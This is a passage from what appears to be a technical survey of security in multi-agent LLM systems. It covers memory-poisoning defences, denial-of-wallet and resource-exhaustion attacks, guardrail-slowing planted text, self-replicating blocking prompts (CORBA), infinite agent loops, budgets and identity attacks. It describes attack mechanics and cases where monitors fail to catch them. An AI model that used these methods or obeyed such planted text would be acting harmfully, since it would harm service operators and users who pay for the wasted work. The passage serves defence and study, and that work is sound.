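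Zha and Wang report 100% compliance for both models they tested, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but don't give the number of trials. Both models are also well behind current ones. The study shows that poisoned shared memory can pass an instruction between agents in real frameworks, but it can't show how fast the instruction would spread among agents today.

### Controlling what enters trusted memory

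Zha and Wang's defence divides memory in two. Agents can save anything to a candidate store, but the framework automatically loads only a trusted store. A candidate c moves to the trusted store under this rule:

Promote(c) = 1 ⇔ Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ Auth(c) ≤ A_max ∧ TTL(c) ≤ T_max

The entry has to fit a fixed format, come from a permitted source, apply within a permitted scope, and stay below set limits on authority and lifetime. Ordinary code checks these conditions, so a model can propose an entry but not approve it. Commands, permissions and free-form instructions for the future fail the format check.

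This rule, like filters for prompt injection, should work better against instructions than against false facts. In the web shop, only the condition on sources could block the false package recommendation, and only if the researcher's summary kept the source label. The rule also excludes useful lessons that don't fit a format, which Zha and Wang accept.

The defence also requires the framework to block an agent's high-risk actions, or seek approval for them, after the agent reads untrusted text. These actions include sending messages to other agents, so the rule would be awkward for a crew. The shop's researcher reads untrusted text in almost every task and could rarely hand over its findings without a person's approval or a separate check. Zha and Wang report that the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated without disrupting legitimate work, but they applied it to only one framework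 and published no figures on its overhead.

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, measured a related defence in more detail. The attacker controlled three of the system's eight agents, which had private and shared memories. The guard checks a record when an agent writes it, retrieves it, moves it from private to shared memory or reuses it from another agent. In a test on long conversations, the full guard kept task success at 73.6%. Removing the check on moves into shared memory lowered success the most, to 60.0%. The share of honest agents' answers that drew on a poisoned record and failed the task also rose, from 0.9% to 14.5%.

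The guard achieved its best results by using the benchmark's answer key to learn which tasks had succeeded, feedback that a real deployment may not have. Without it, success in a test on choosing actions in apps fell from 88.4% to 67.7%, barely above the 65.0% for a version that kept the feedback but filtered records only at retrieval. The guard also depends on the system having accurate records of who wrote what. With no attack, it lowered task success by at most 1.5 points and raised it by up to 7.0.

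### Signatures, namespaces and write rights

Torra and Bras-Amorós (2026), in *Memory poisoning and secure multi-agent systems*, argue that established cryptography can prevent some poisoning. A hash would reveal any later change to a record, and a signature would show who wrote the record. Linking the hashes in a chain would make the memory append-only, so nobody could rewrite an old entry undetected.

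These measures would expose an attacker who edits the database directly, as the Ruflo flaw allowed, unless the attacker can also use the signing keys. They would not stop the false package recommendation, because the researcher would sign it like any other finding. The signature would still help with cleanup, as source labels do. Coordination would suffer little, since all agents could still read everything. But an append-only store can't merge or delete outdated records the way CrewAI does, so agents would have to add corrections and make sure that readers prefer them.

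Torra and Bras-Amorós's most developed proposal hides an agent's queries from an untrusted database. The agent sends random-looking queries to two servers that hold identical copies of the database. The queries differ only at the wanted item, so the agent can recover it by combining the two replies. Neither server learns what the agent looked up unless the two collude. This prevents an attacker from tailoring false information to the query, but a false record already in both copies can still reach the agent. Torra and Bras-Amorós built a working prototype that retrieves logical rules by exact name, whereas most agent memory searches text by similarity. They did not test the prototype against an attack. They describe poisoning through ordinary interaction between agents as the hardest case.

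Namespaces limit who can read a bad record. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment called MemLeak, in which any one of three measures could stop one user's entries from reaching another: dividing the store by user, filtering records by owner, or checking the owner of retrieved text. These measures would block the hospital analyst's definition of "last year", but they would also prevent colleagues from reusing correct queries. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists repeated work, fragmented context and more messages between agents as the usual drawbacks of isolated memories.

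Restricting write access limits which agents can create a bad record. Giving the researcher agent read-only access requires less coordination than full isolation, because every agent can still read the shared store, but someone has to transfer the researcher's useful findings into it. The important boundary is between agents with different permissions, so agents that read the open web should not write to memory that a more powerful agent loads.

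Drawing these boundaries after an attack is much harder. *Airlock* (2026) describes a smart-home service in which one corrupted schedule entry affected every later turn of an assistant through shared memory. By the time an alert fired, the error had already reached commands not yet issued. Stopping the whole team of agents protected the lamps but shut down the assistant, and blocking all device commands also disabled an unrelated automation agent.

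### Where testing is thin

Researchers have tested shared stores much less than single-agent memory. MPBench alone has 3,240 attack cases, all against individual assistants. In studies of shared stores, Yang, Li and colleagues used 34 conventions, and Ahn and Chang used 300 target questions. Xiong and colleagues ran far more trials, but in their own test system. None of the three studies tested CrewAI's built-in memory or LangGraph's shared state, so their rates don't apply directly to either framework. The most worrying case for a crew like the web shop's is poisoned memory passing from an agent with few permissions to one with many. Zha and Wang demonstrated this but didn't report how often it succeeds.

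## Resource exhaustion caused by an attacker

An attacker who can't steal the web shop's data or change its crew's memory might still stop the crew from working, or make it very expensive to run. Agents use server memory, disk space, time, and tokens that the model provider bills for. An ordinary website's code largely determines how much work each request causes, but in an agent the model chooses the steps, so one sentence can start a thousand downloads or a hundred model calls.

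A denial-of-service attack makes a service unavailable, for instance by filling its disk. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the victim pays for extra work that the attacker causes. The agent often still completes the task, so the bill may be the only sign of trouble. Researchers first defined denial of wallet for cloud services that charge for each use, according to *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). A spending limit keeps the bill from growing indefinitely, but it can turn the attack into a denial of service, because the attacker can use up the budget and interrupt the task.

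### Memory and disk space

In *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (USENIX Security 2026), Luo, Dai and colleagues searched 20 open-source agents for ways to exhaust memory or disk space. They assumed an attacker who can only send prompts through the agent's public web page. The attacker's approach depends on when the agent releases stored data.

| When the agent releases the data | How an attacker exhausts the resource | Suspect operations | Confirmed flaws |
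|---|---|---|---|
| After one turn | One prompt with a huge demand | 1,566 | 17 |
| At the end of the session | Many requests in one session | 286 | 5 |
| Never | Many requests over any number of sessions | 173 | 14 |

One agent in the first group loaded every web address in a request, even if the same address appeared a thousand times, and kept all the copies in memory until the turn ended. An agent in the second group added every database result to the session's history. By default it did not send that history to the model, so the model's limit on input length never stopped the growth. All 14 flaws in the third group involve files that stay on disk. About 8% of the suspect operations in this group were real flaws, compared with 1% in the first.

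The team's tool, AgentDoS, works in two stages. It first searches the source code for operations that store data, such as adding to a list, parsing a web page or writing a file. It follows the code that runs afterwards, including the code that deletes a session, to find when the data is removed. It then discards operations that a user's input cannot affect or that already have a size limit.

In the second stage, AgentDoS runs the agent. A language model receives the agent's system prompt and the names of the functions that lead to a suspect operation, and writes an ordinary-sounding request that should trigger it. AgentDoS measures the result and gives each request a score:

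score = 0.5F + 0.5R − N

F measures how well the request targets the operation, R is the percentage of the machine's memory or disk that the request uses, and N is the number of times AgentDoS has already selected it. Subtracting N keeps the search from getting stuck on one request. The model rewrites the request with the highest score, first to reach the operation and then to use more memory or disk. AgentDoS reports a flaw only if the agent stops responding.

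The tool found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 agents. By publication, Luo and colleagues had received 15 CVEs for these flaws, all in AutoGPT, SuperAGI and AgentScope. AutoGen has one flaw, which lets a single prompt exhaust the server's memory. Luo and colleagues did not test CrewAI or LangGraph. They gave each agent the minimum hardware its developers specify, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space if they specify none. A larger server would take longer to fill.

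Luo and colleagues report that AgentDoS finds 94.7% of flaws, but this is probably too high. The figure counts only two missed flaws, which the team found by checking 103 of the operations that AgentDoS had not flagged. Those 103 were about 5% of the total, so AgentDoS may have missed around 40 flaws in all. The true share may therefore be closer to half, though two cases are too few for a precise estimate.

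Limiting single requests isn't enough, because the agent never deletes the files it downloads for tasks such as literature reviews. A 30-second timeout keeps each download to about 300 MB, and each session allows about ten turns. With one download per session, an attacker could still fill 100 GB of free space in 334 sessions, which would take less than three hours. With ten downloads per session, 34 sessions would be enough.

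The attacker could also stop just before the disk is full. The next honest user's download would then cause the failure, and that user would appear responsible.

AutoGPT's developers fixed a similar flaw by limiting each download to 100 MB and each task's folder to 1 GB. AutoGPT now also deletes the folder when the task ends, so only running tasks take up disk space. Other developers may hesitate to delete files because they can't predict what an agent will need later.

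### Why long runs are expensive

Token use grows quickly even without an attacker, because an agent usually resends its history with every model call. Suppose the first call contains b tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and each turn adds c tokens of tool calls and results. The second call then contains b + c tokens, the third b + 2c, and so on. The total input over n calls is:

nb + c(1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = nb + cn(n − 1)/2

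If b = 2,000 and c = 1,000, then 25 calls use 50,000 + 300,000 = 350,000 tokens, and 100 calls use 200,000 + 4,950,000 = 5.15 million. Four times as many calls therefore use almost 15 times as many tokens.

An attacker can increase the token total by making tool results longer or the run last longer. If a single tool result contains 10,000 extra tokens and arrives after the first of 25 calls, the agent resends those tokens in each of the remaining 24 calls, which adds 240,000 tokens.

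Zhang and colleagues ran a small test with a document search tool that added 400 tokens of padding to its results. When it padded only the first result, each of the three later calls contained 404 to 407 extra tokens. When it padded every result, the excess grew from 404 to 812 and then 1,214 tokens. The agent completed the task correctly in every session.

Token use also depends on what a framework passes between agents. If four agents make 25 calls each and start with only a short task description, they use about 1.4 million tokens in total, compared with 5.15 million for one agent that makes all 100 calls. With an AutoGen handoff, most of this reduction is lost because the next agent receives the whole conversation.

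With prompt caching, the provider reuses its earlier processing of the unchanged part of a prompt and charges less for those tokens. If a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price and all resent text comes from the cache, the run of 100 calls costs as much as about 606,000 full-price tokens, and the run of 25 calls as much as about 58,000. Both bills fall by more than 80%, but the longer run still costs about ten times as much as the shorter one.

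### Tools that prolong a run

A malicious tool can make an agent take many unnecessary steps and still return the right answer. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built such tools in *Beyond Max Tokens* for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They changed only text that the model reads. Each altered tool required a long, useless argument in every call, replied that more steps remained, and returned the real result only after the last step. A search program tried small changes in wording and kept those that produced the longest runs.

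The team tested six models on 464 tasks. Average output under attack ranged from about 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per task. The smallest increase was 66-fold and the largest was 658-fold, for Mistral Large, whose average rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. The abstract calls the 658-fold rise an increase in cost, but it is measured in output tokens, not dollars, and it is so high partly because the model's normal output is so short.

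The agent went through the resource-intensive steps and still solved the task in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and task set. Safety models that read the whole run flagged less than 3% of the attacks, probably because the text contains nothing harmful. The attack also roughly halved the speed of other work on the same server.

These experiments ran in an emulator with simulated tool results, and each task involved only one tool. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on a working installation of the assistant OpenClaw with three commercial models. They hid the attack in a skill, an add-on package of instructions and scripts that users can install from a public registry.

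The OpenClaw agents could run code, and some wrote a short script to produce the useless text instead of generating it token by token. Output grew by a factor of 2 to 16, far less than in the emulator. Input grew by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4, mainly because the agents kept resending a longer history. At list prices, the cost of a request to Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from about 2 cents to as much as 29 cents. In the most demanding version of the attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used about a dollar's worth of tokens without returning the answer. Dong and colleagues compared each attack with a typical request, not necessarily for the same task, so these factors are approximate.

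Their data also shows that caching does not help every model equally. About 91% of Gemini's input came from the cache both with and without the attack, so a discount on cached tokens would lower both bills by the same proportion and leave the 16-fold increase in input cost unchanged. Most of Claude's extra input was cached, so if cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, its increase in input cost would shrink from 5.1-fold to about 3.1-fold.

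Zhang and colleagues studied a tool that the victim has already approved but whose results an attacker now controls. A list of approved tools doesn't block it, because its name and description stay the same. In 243 sessions with six families of models, total input was up to 14,293 times the input of the first call. This ratio is high for any long run, and is already 175 in the harmless example of 25 calls above.

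The 69 attacked sessions with price data cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most, while none of the nine harmless sessions cost more than 2.5 cents. However, the harmless sessions involved a different task. When the team compared attacked and harmless runs of four turns each, the attacks raised the cost by at most 31%, so most of the expense in the longer sessions probably came from extra turns.

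### Slowing down the safety check

Many agents have a guardrail, often a second model, that checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. The agent has to wait for the verdict, so an attacker can stall it by making the guardrail reason for longer. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this by planting text in content that agents read. The guardrail treated the text, which resembled its own safety checklist, as part of its analysis and worked through far more questions than it needed to.

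The attack made the reasoning of eight guardrail models 13 to 63 times longer. On one of those models, six earlier attacks made the reasoning at most 1.2 times longer. Many of those earlier attacks gave the model an unrelated puzzle, which a guardrail usually inspects rather than solves.

The team also attacked a LangGraph system in which a guardrail checked the messages between agents. In the worst case, a single check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as usual. On average, checks took 10 times as long as usual when the text was planted in tool results and 8 times as long when it was planted in agents' messages. Agents often removed security terms when they rewrote the planted text, but tables, headings and figures tended to survive and could still trigger long reasoning. When four worker agents shared one guardrail, a poisoned document given to one of them made the others wait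 about two minutes and reduced the system's throughput by 23.3%.

Planted text can also cause repeated delays. A poisoned README file made a coding agent's safety reasoning 26 times longer on average. The file stays in the repository, so it would affect every later session that reads it, including other developers' sessions.

If a guardrail has a time limit, developers must choose whether to allow an action when its check times out (fail open) or block it (fail closed), as they must when a sandbox is missing. A 30-second limit was tested on ten shopping tasks. When the system failed open, the agent submitted a payment without a safety review. When it failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks, compared with five without an attack.

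Blocking is still the better choice for payments and code changes, since the shop can repeat a stopped task more easily than it can reverse a bad payment. Giving each agent its own share of guardrail time would also keep one poisoned document from delaying the whole crew.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues argue that more capable guardrail models are more vulnerable because they follow the planted structure more faithfully, but their results are mixed. In the web test, the attack slowed GPT-4o mini 28-fold but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 only 7-fold.

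An attacker can also slow an agent down with data that contains no text meant to influence a model. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) used LangChain to build a prototype agent that monitors a computer network, then replayed network traffic to it, which increased the computing load and delayed the agent's updates. A delay matters more for a monitoring agent than for the web shop's crew, because an attacker could attack the network again during the delay.

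### Limits and honest long tasks

Developers can limit what one call, one session or one user may consume. A limit per call stops a single huge download, but smaller ones can still add up, as the 300 MB downloads did. A limit per session, such as a framework's step limit, caps what one run can consume. It did not prevent the attack by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, which tended to use up whatever the limit allowed. An attacker who can open new sessions also gets a new allowance with each one.

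A limit per user closes that gap if new accounts are hard to get and the attacker is the user. When the attack comes from a tool or a web page instead, the extra work counts against the victim's limit and may lock the victim out.

Fixed limits also interrupt legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues applied a limit of five consecutive turns with tool calls to 60 harmless workflows of 8 to 12 steps, and it stopped all of them at the sixth turn. When they enforced the limit only if the history was growing unusually fast, it stopped none, although a separate spending limit still stopped seven.

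A spending limit that takes effect near the end of a task can waste money, because the victim pays for most of the work and gets no result. In a test of 24 tasks, a fixed budget of 10 cents interrupted nine, each after the agent had reached nine of ten milestones. A budget that could rise to 16 cents after verified progress let 22 tasks finish, compared with 13 under the fixed budget. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra money alone may explain the difference.

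Their full defence limits prompt size, prompt growth, tool calls and total cost. It stopped all 41 recorded attacks when they were replayed. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the team also constructed runs that stayed below the growth limit. One of the other limits stopped each run before it cost more than about 10 cents.

Shortening the history reduces the cost without ending the task. Zhang and colleagues replaced old tool results with short summaries produced by ordinary code, which adds no model calls. On tasks that depended on earlier results, the agent succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. With the old results deleted instead, the agent succeeded in only 2 of 12 cases with each provider. In a separate set of tasks, keeping the full history cost 21% to 30% more than using summaries.

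Developers who build agents cannot count on tool authors to set such limits. In a random sample of 95 public MCP projects, Zhang and colleagues found such safeguards in 17, and only one limited cost. When they reported the risk to the maintainers of MCP's Python library, the maintainers replied that the application has to control what it sends back to the model.

### Bounded Autonomy

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter defence, in which software outside the agent controls all token use. This software divides the task into fixed subtasks before the run begins. It gives each subtask a token budget once, based on what past harmless runs needed, and the agent cannot renew it by retrying, changing its plan or taking a new name. A subtask that depends on an earlier one gets its budget only after the software has confirmed in a trusted source, such as an order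 database, that the earlier one is complete.

Every model call goes through a gateway. Before the call, the gateway reserves enough tokens for the prompt and the longest permitted reply, and afterwards it returns what the call did not use. The total allowance H is always divided into three parts:

H = S + P + A

S is what the run has spent, P is what the gateway has reserved for calls in progress, and A is everything still available. No call can use more than its reservation, so S can never exceed H.

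If a subtask runs out of tokens or keeps repeating itself, the software freezes it. The agent may get a limited number of attempts to continue, using tokens from a shared recovery pool that can't be refilled during the run. Suppose the web shop allows one million tokens for a run and sets aside 10% for recovery. A malicious page that keeps the researcher searching could use up the researcher's budget and then at most 100,000 more tokens. The remaining tokens are safe, but the coder can't begin without the research, so the attacker may still prevent the task from finishing.

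Chen and colleagues report that their system limited the number of tokens attacks could use and preserved performance on harmless tasks. The token limit must hold if every call goes through the gateway and the gateway counts correctly. Memory and disk space need separate limits.

The defence can still interrupt legitimate work. A subtask that needs far more tokens than earlier ones runs out just as an attacked one does, and has to draw on the same recovery pool. The system also works better for tasks whose results software can check. Software can confirm a refund in a database, but the web shop has no record that would show whether the researcher has found a suitable library.

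## Endless loops between agents

A crew can use up its budget without an attacker if its agents keep giving each other work. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure an infinite agentic loop and defines it as a feedback path that keeps triggering costly or state-growing actions without an effective bound. A feedback path is a series of steps that leads back to its own start. Costly actions include model calls, tool calls and runs of other agents. State-growing actions add to what the next repetition has to process, such as the message history. A bound is effective if it covers the whole path and applies regardless of what the model outputs.

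An ordinary programming loop usually ends on a condition that the code alone determines. For example, a loop over 500 orders ends after the 500th. The exit from an agentic loop often depends on a model's reply, such as a reviewer's approval. A loop is "infinite" if nothing guarantees that it will end, even if every run so far has ended after two rounds. A long, useful run that repeats the same steps hundreds of times is not infinite if a limit would eventually stop it. A crew that repeats useless work until it reaches a turn limit is not in an infinite loop either, although it can still waste a lot of money.

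### A reviewer and a coder that never agree

Suppose the web shop's staff ask for monthly sales totals without mentioning refunds, and the file contains a March order that the shop refunded in April. The coder subtracts the refund from April's total, and the reviewer objects that March's total is now too high. The manager passes on the comment, and the coder moves the refund to March. The reviewer, which sees only the current version of the code, then objects that April's total doesn't match the money that left the account in April, so the coder moves the refund back to April.

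Each of the reviewer's comments is reasonable, and each of the coder's revisions addresses the previous comment. CrewAI's default limit of 20 iterations applies to a single task, according to CrewAI's *Customizing Agents*, and each revision is a new task. If the coder needs six model calls per revision and the reviewer needs two, neither comes close to the limit.

The manager is also an agent and delegates twice per round, so the same limit of 20 would stop it after ten rounds and about 100 model calls by the crew. If the shop's own program instead repeated the cycle until the reviewer approved, there would be no limit on the number of rounds.

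### Where the loops come from

Some feedback paths between agents are built into the framework. An AutoGen group chat selects another speaker after each message, and a CrewAI agent with delegation enabled can pass a task to another agent, which can pass it back. In the title of a 2024 issue report cited by Hou and colleagues, a CrewAI user blamed the delegation setting for an infinite loop. CrewAI disables delegation by default, so a developer has to turn it on.

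Other loops come from the developer's own graph or retry code. In the LiteRAG project, a planner prompts a model repeatedly until it returns a plan in the right format. The code discards the error when a reply is in the wrong format, and it sends rejected plans back to the same model call. It sets no limit on attempts, time or tokens.

A model's replies can also keep a loop running. NVIDIA's AI virtual assistant, an example application, calls a model inside a loop that ends only when the model requests a tool or returns usable text. After an empty reply, the code adds a message asking for "a real output" and calls the model again with the longer history.

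The NVIDIA code is structured as a single LangGraph node. LangGraph's step limit would not stop this loop, because the limit counts super-steps and all the repeated calls happen within one super-step. The developer wrote the loop, but the model's replies determine how long it lasts.

### Searching 6,549 projects

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for such loops without running the agents. It first converts a project's Python code into a common description that works for any of eight frameworks. The description lists model and tool calls, conditions that control repetition, changes to saved state, exits and limits. It also includes connections made only through the framework. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can register an edge from the reviewer to the coder without calling the coder directly in the code.

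IAL-Scan then joins these elements into a graph and searches for groups of steps in which each step can lead to every other. It keeps a group if an agent's normal entry point leads to it and the group contains an action that is costly or makes the state grow. For each remaining group, it identifies what controls the repetition and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A turn limit on one agent doesn't count if an outer loop can start that agent again. Finally, GPT-5.5 examines unclear candidates and can remove them but not add new ones.

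The team applied the tool to 6,549 GitHub projects, leaving out tutorials and the frameworks themselves. The projects used LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, LlamaIndex, the OpenAI Agents SDK, Google ADK or Semantic Kernel. The code analysis found 340 possible loops in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 narrowed these to 74. Two researchers read the code for each and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects.

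LangGraph accounted for 23 of the 68 confirmed loops, AutoGen for 22 and CrewAI for four. These counts don't show which framework is riskiest, because they depend on how many projects use each one. Only 14 of the loops were agent-to-agent conversations with no turn limit, and another five involved delegation, evaluation or a similar cycle. Unlimited retries (17) and repeated tool calls (16) made up almost half, and a single agent can produce either kind.

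The six false positives were real cycles with limits that the tool had missed. In two of them, a step limit or counter was outside the loop's body. In the other four, the limits were a framework's default of three iterations, a cap of two tool calls, a combination of retry limits and timeouts, and an exchange fixed at two turns.

About 0.7% of the projects had a confirmed loop, but the true share is probably higher. Further searches of the 264 projects, using a coding agent and direct prompts to GPT-5.5, found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. The other 6,285 projects did not get this second check. The result also varies with the model's judgement. In three runs on the same candidates, IAL-Scan kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops.

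The researchers confirmed the loops by reading code, so the study does not show how often real runs get stuck, but there is some evidence that they do. Hou and colleagues cite a 2026 issue report about a LangGraph agent that looped until it reached the framework's limit. Nova Pro also got stuck in Nguyen and Husain's experiment, though most of the prompts there were attacks.

An outsider could also trigger some of these loops on purpose. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can only submit normal inputs, such as documents or support tickets. In LiteRAG, a request that reliably produced badly formatted plans would be enough to cause a loop.

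### One message that blocks a group

An attacker can also create a loop that the developer never built. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which one message makes an agent repeat the message and pass it on. Agents that receive it do the same, so they stop doing useful work.

The paper considers an agent blocked from a given step if it gives the blocking reply at every later step. CORBA's prompt makes an agent produce a reply that works as the same prompt. This reply goes back to the agent, which keeps it blocked, and to its neighbours, which spreads the attack. If every agent obeys, the attack eventually blocks every agent that the first one can reach, directly or through other agents.

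The attack does not block every agent. The team ran ten trials per setting in AutoGen and Camel, another open-source agent framework, with agents holding open conversations rather than completing assigned tasks. In groups of ten where all agents shared the chat, the share of agents blocked ranged from 30% with GPT-3.5 Turbo in AutoGen to 92% with GPT-4o mini in Camel. The attack reached its peak after about two turns.

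A simpler attack injected an instruction for agents to repeat their last action 100 times and ask the others to do the same. It blocked 31% to 64% of the agents in groups of ten. In a shared chat, CORBA did better only in the larger groups. The simpler attack did slightly better on average in groups of three and five.

The difference was clearer when each agent could reach only some of the others. The ranges in the table cover GPT-4o mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

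| Layout | Agents blocked by CORBA | Turns to peak | Agents blocked by simpler injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 92–98% | 3.7–4.4 | 72–82% |
| Cycle | 85–98% | 4.4–5.5 | 47–57% |
| Chain | 78–88% | 5.5–6.7 | 43–45% |
| Tree | 57–92% | 4.9–7.6 | 37–52% |
| Random | 67–75% | 5.8–6.3 | 32–57% |

The star is the layout most like the web shop's crew, with the manager in the middle. CORBA may not block 92% of a CrewAI crew, though, because the study did not include CrewAI, and a CrewAI manager may reword a message before passing it on. All four models are also far behind current ones.

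GPT-4o, used as a monitor, stopped fewer than a quarter of the attacks. But it was instructed to watch for violence, pornography and other safety hazards, and a message containing only a request to repeat it has none of these. A check for agents that keep sending the same text would probably do better, at least until an attacker varied the wording.

### Accidental and deliberate loops compared

| Measure | Accidental loop | CORBA |
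|---|---|---|
| Cause | An input that the agents can't finish processing | One planted message |
| Agents affected | Those on the feedback path | 22–100% of the group, depending on the setting |
| Turns to full effect | Not measured | About 2 in a shared chat, 4–8 in other layouts |
| Work during the loop | New attempts, one of which may succeed | None from blocked agents |
| Needs a missing limit | Yes, by definition | No |
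| Tokens or money used | Not measured | Not measured |

The most important difference for defence is that an accidental infinite loop requires a missing limit, while a CORBA attack does not. A turn limit stops an accidental loop, and the last draft may still be useful. The same limit would end a CORBA attack, but the agents would have spent their turns repeating a message. IAL-Scan could therefore find nothing wrong with a project that CORBA can still disable.

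### What the frameworks' limits count

| Framework | Control | What it counts | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, Python | Recursion limit | Super-steps in a run | 10,007 |
| LangGraph, JavaScript | Recursion limit | Super-steps in a run | 25 |
| CrewAI | Maximum iterations | One agent's iterations on one task | 20 (25 in another guide) |
| CrewAI | Maximum execution time | Seconds on a task | Optional |
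| CrewAI | Maximum request rate | Requests per minute | Optional |
| AutoGen | Termination conditions | Messages, tokens, seconds, a phrase or a handoff | The developer chooses |

LangGraph's Python limit of 10,007 steps is probably too high to control costs. If each call adds 1,000 tokens to the prompt, as in the earlier cost example, the prompt reaches a million tokens after about 1,000 calls. By then, the run has used about 500 million input tokens, which cost $500 at a dollar per million without caching. Many models would reject a longer prompt, so the run would probably fail long before reaching the limit.

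Developers may not know which limit applies to their graph. LangChain's *recursion_limit*, a reference page for its core Python library, still gives the default as 25, about 1/400 of the default on the current LangGraph page. Developers can set the limit for each run or change the default through an environment variable. LangChain suggests raising the limit for complex graphs that reach it naturally, but this lets a graph that is actually stuck run for longer.

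When a run exceeds the limit, LangGraph raises an error and does not return the state, as LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* explains. A node can avoid this by checking how many steps remain and ending early. A CrewAI agent near its limit tries to give its best answer. This preserves some work, but the shop's manager might present the coder's last draft as finished even though the reviewer had rejected it.

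CrewAI's time limit can stop a slow loop that uses few iterations. Its request rate limit only slows a loop. At ten requests a minute, an agent can still make 14,400 requests a day.

AutoGen's termination conditions cover more kinds of consumption, but some are more reliable than others. A limit on messages works whatever the agents write. A condition that stops the run at a word such as "TERMINATE" depends on a model writing that word, which agents blocked by the CORBA attack would never do. Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.conditions* lists separate caps for prompt tokens, completion tokens and the total, but these work only if agents report their token usage.

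Microsoft also notes that a team checks its conditions once per response, even if the response contains several inner messages. An agent that loops inside a single response can therefore exceed a message or token limit before the next check, much as the NVIDIA loop could run inside one LangGraph super-step.

Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks apply default budgets to the whole feedback path and warn developers about cycles without a limit. LangGraph already checks a graph's structure before a run, such as whether any nodes have no connections, so the warning would fit naturally into that check.

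### When every agent stays within its limit

Limits on separate agents multiply when one agent can start another. Suppose the web shop's manager is limited to 20 iterations and starts one task in each, and each task allows another 20 iterations. If each iteration makes one model call, the run can make 20 + 20 × 20 = 420 calls without any agent exceeding its limit. If the workers can delegate to another level of agents in the same way, the maximum rises to 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 calls.

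Retries multiply the total again. If a program restarts a failed run up to three times, the two-level crew can make 1,680 calls over four attempts. Parallel work has a similar effect in LangGraph, where ten workers that each call a model once per super-step can make 250 calls within a limit of 25 super-steps.

### One budget for the whole run

A shared budget prevents this by making every agent and every retry draw on the same total. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, use this approach in a coding system built on LangGraph. Each budget has six parts: iterations, calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. An agent with budget B can give budgets B₁ to Bₖ to k other agents only if

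c + B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₖ ≤ B

where c is what the agent uses itself. The rule has to hold for each of the six parts. An agent that starts no others can't exceed its own budget. An agent that does start others can't exceed its budget either, because its own use and everything it has given away fit within B. Repeating this argument up to the orchestrator shows that the whole run stays within the first budget, however many times agents retry.

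In the paper's example, an orchestrator has a budget of 30 iterations, 100 calls and 500,000 tokens. Its three agents get 15, 5 and 10 iterations, and their token budgets add up to 160,000. The system can check these sums before it makes any model call. The three agents' budgets use up all 30 iterations and all 100 calls, so under the full rule the orchestrator could take no steps of its own. A developer who copied the example would have to reserve some iterations and calls for the orchestrator.

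The proof assumes that the system knows the cost of each action in advance. But model replies vary in length, and when costs vary, Talluri and colleagues guarantee only the expected total. The gateway in *Bounded Autonomy* avoids this problem for tokens by reserving enough of them for the longest permitted reply.

Talluri and colleagues found that the budget check takes 0.65 microseconds, which is negligible next to a model call. They used a stand-in for real coding tasks and left full benchmark runs for future work, so there is no evidence yet on how often such budgets would interrupt useful work.

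The web shop could limit each run to 100 model calls: 20 for the manager, 15 for the researcher, 40 for the coder and 25 for the reviewer. At six calls per version, the coder could write at most six versions of the sales function, no matter how many tasks the manager created. A limit of three review rounds would end the dispute sooner. The crew could then show a staff member the latest code and the reviewer's conflicting comments, and ask which month the refund belongs to.

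## Manipulation of agent identity

A separate budget for each agent works only if the software can tell the agents apart. If the web shop's researcher could pass as the coder, it could use the coder's 40 model calls as well as its own 15. Instructions and permissions have the same weakness, because what an agent may request or do also depends on its identity.

### Role, name and credential

An agent's "identity" can mean its role (the instructions for how the model should behave), its name (the label on its messages) or its credential (the key or token that gives its tools access to a service). An attacker can target each one separately.

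| Identity | Attack | In the web shop's crew |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Shared-configuration tampering: changing the text that defines an agent | Someone edits the reviewer's goal so that it approves code without security checks |
| Name | Impersonation: making a message appear to come from another agent | A web page contains text that looks like an order from the manager |
| Credential | Confused deputy: getting an agent to use its permission for someone who lacks it | The researcher, which has no task that involves writing to the repository, gets the coder to add a malicious package |

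A confused deputy attack doesn't require a false identity, so it can involve a real coding agent with a genuine token. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that accepts a request from a less privileged agent as a legitimate instruction. It attributes this partly to training, since models generally don't learn to question the authority behind a prompt.

### Editing an agent's role

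A CrewAI project usually keeps its roles and tasks in text files next to the code. The framework loads these files for each run, so one edit to them can affect every later run. Suppose a pull request (a proposed code change) edits a reviewer agent's goal from finding security faults to approving any code that runs. The agent keeps its name, and the logs still show that it approved each code change. The model can't detect that its goal was replaced because its prompt contains only the new text.

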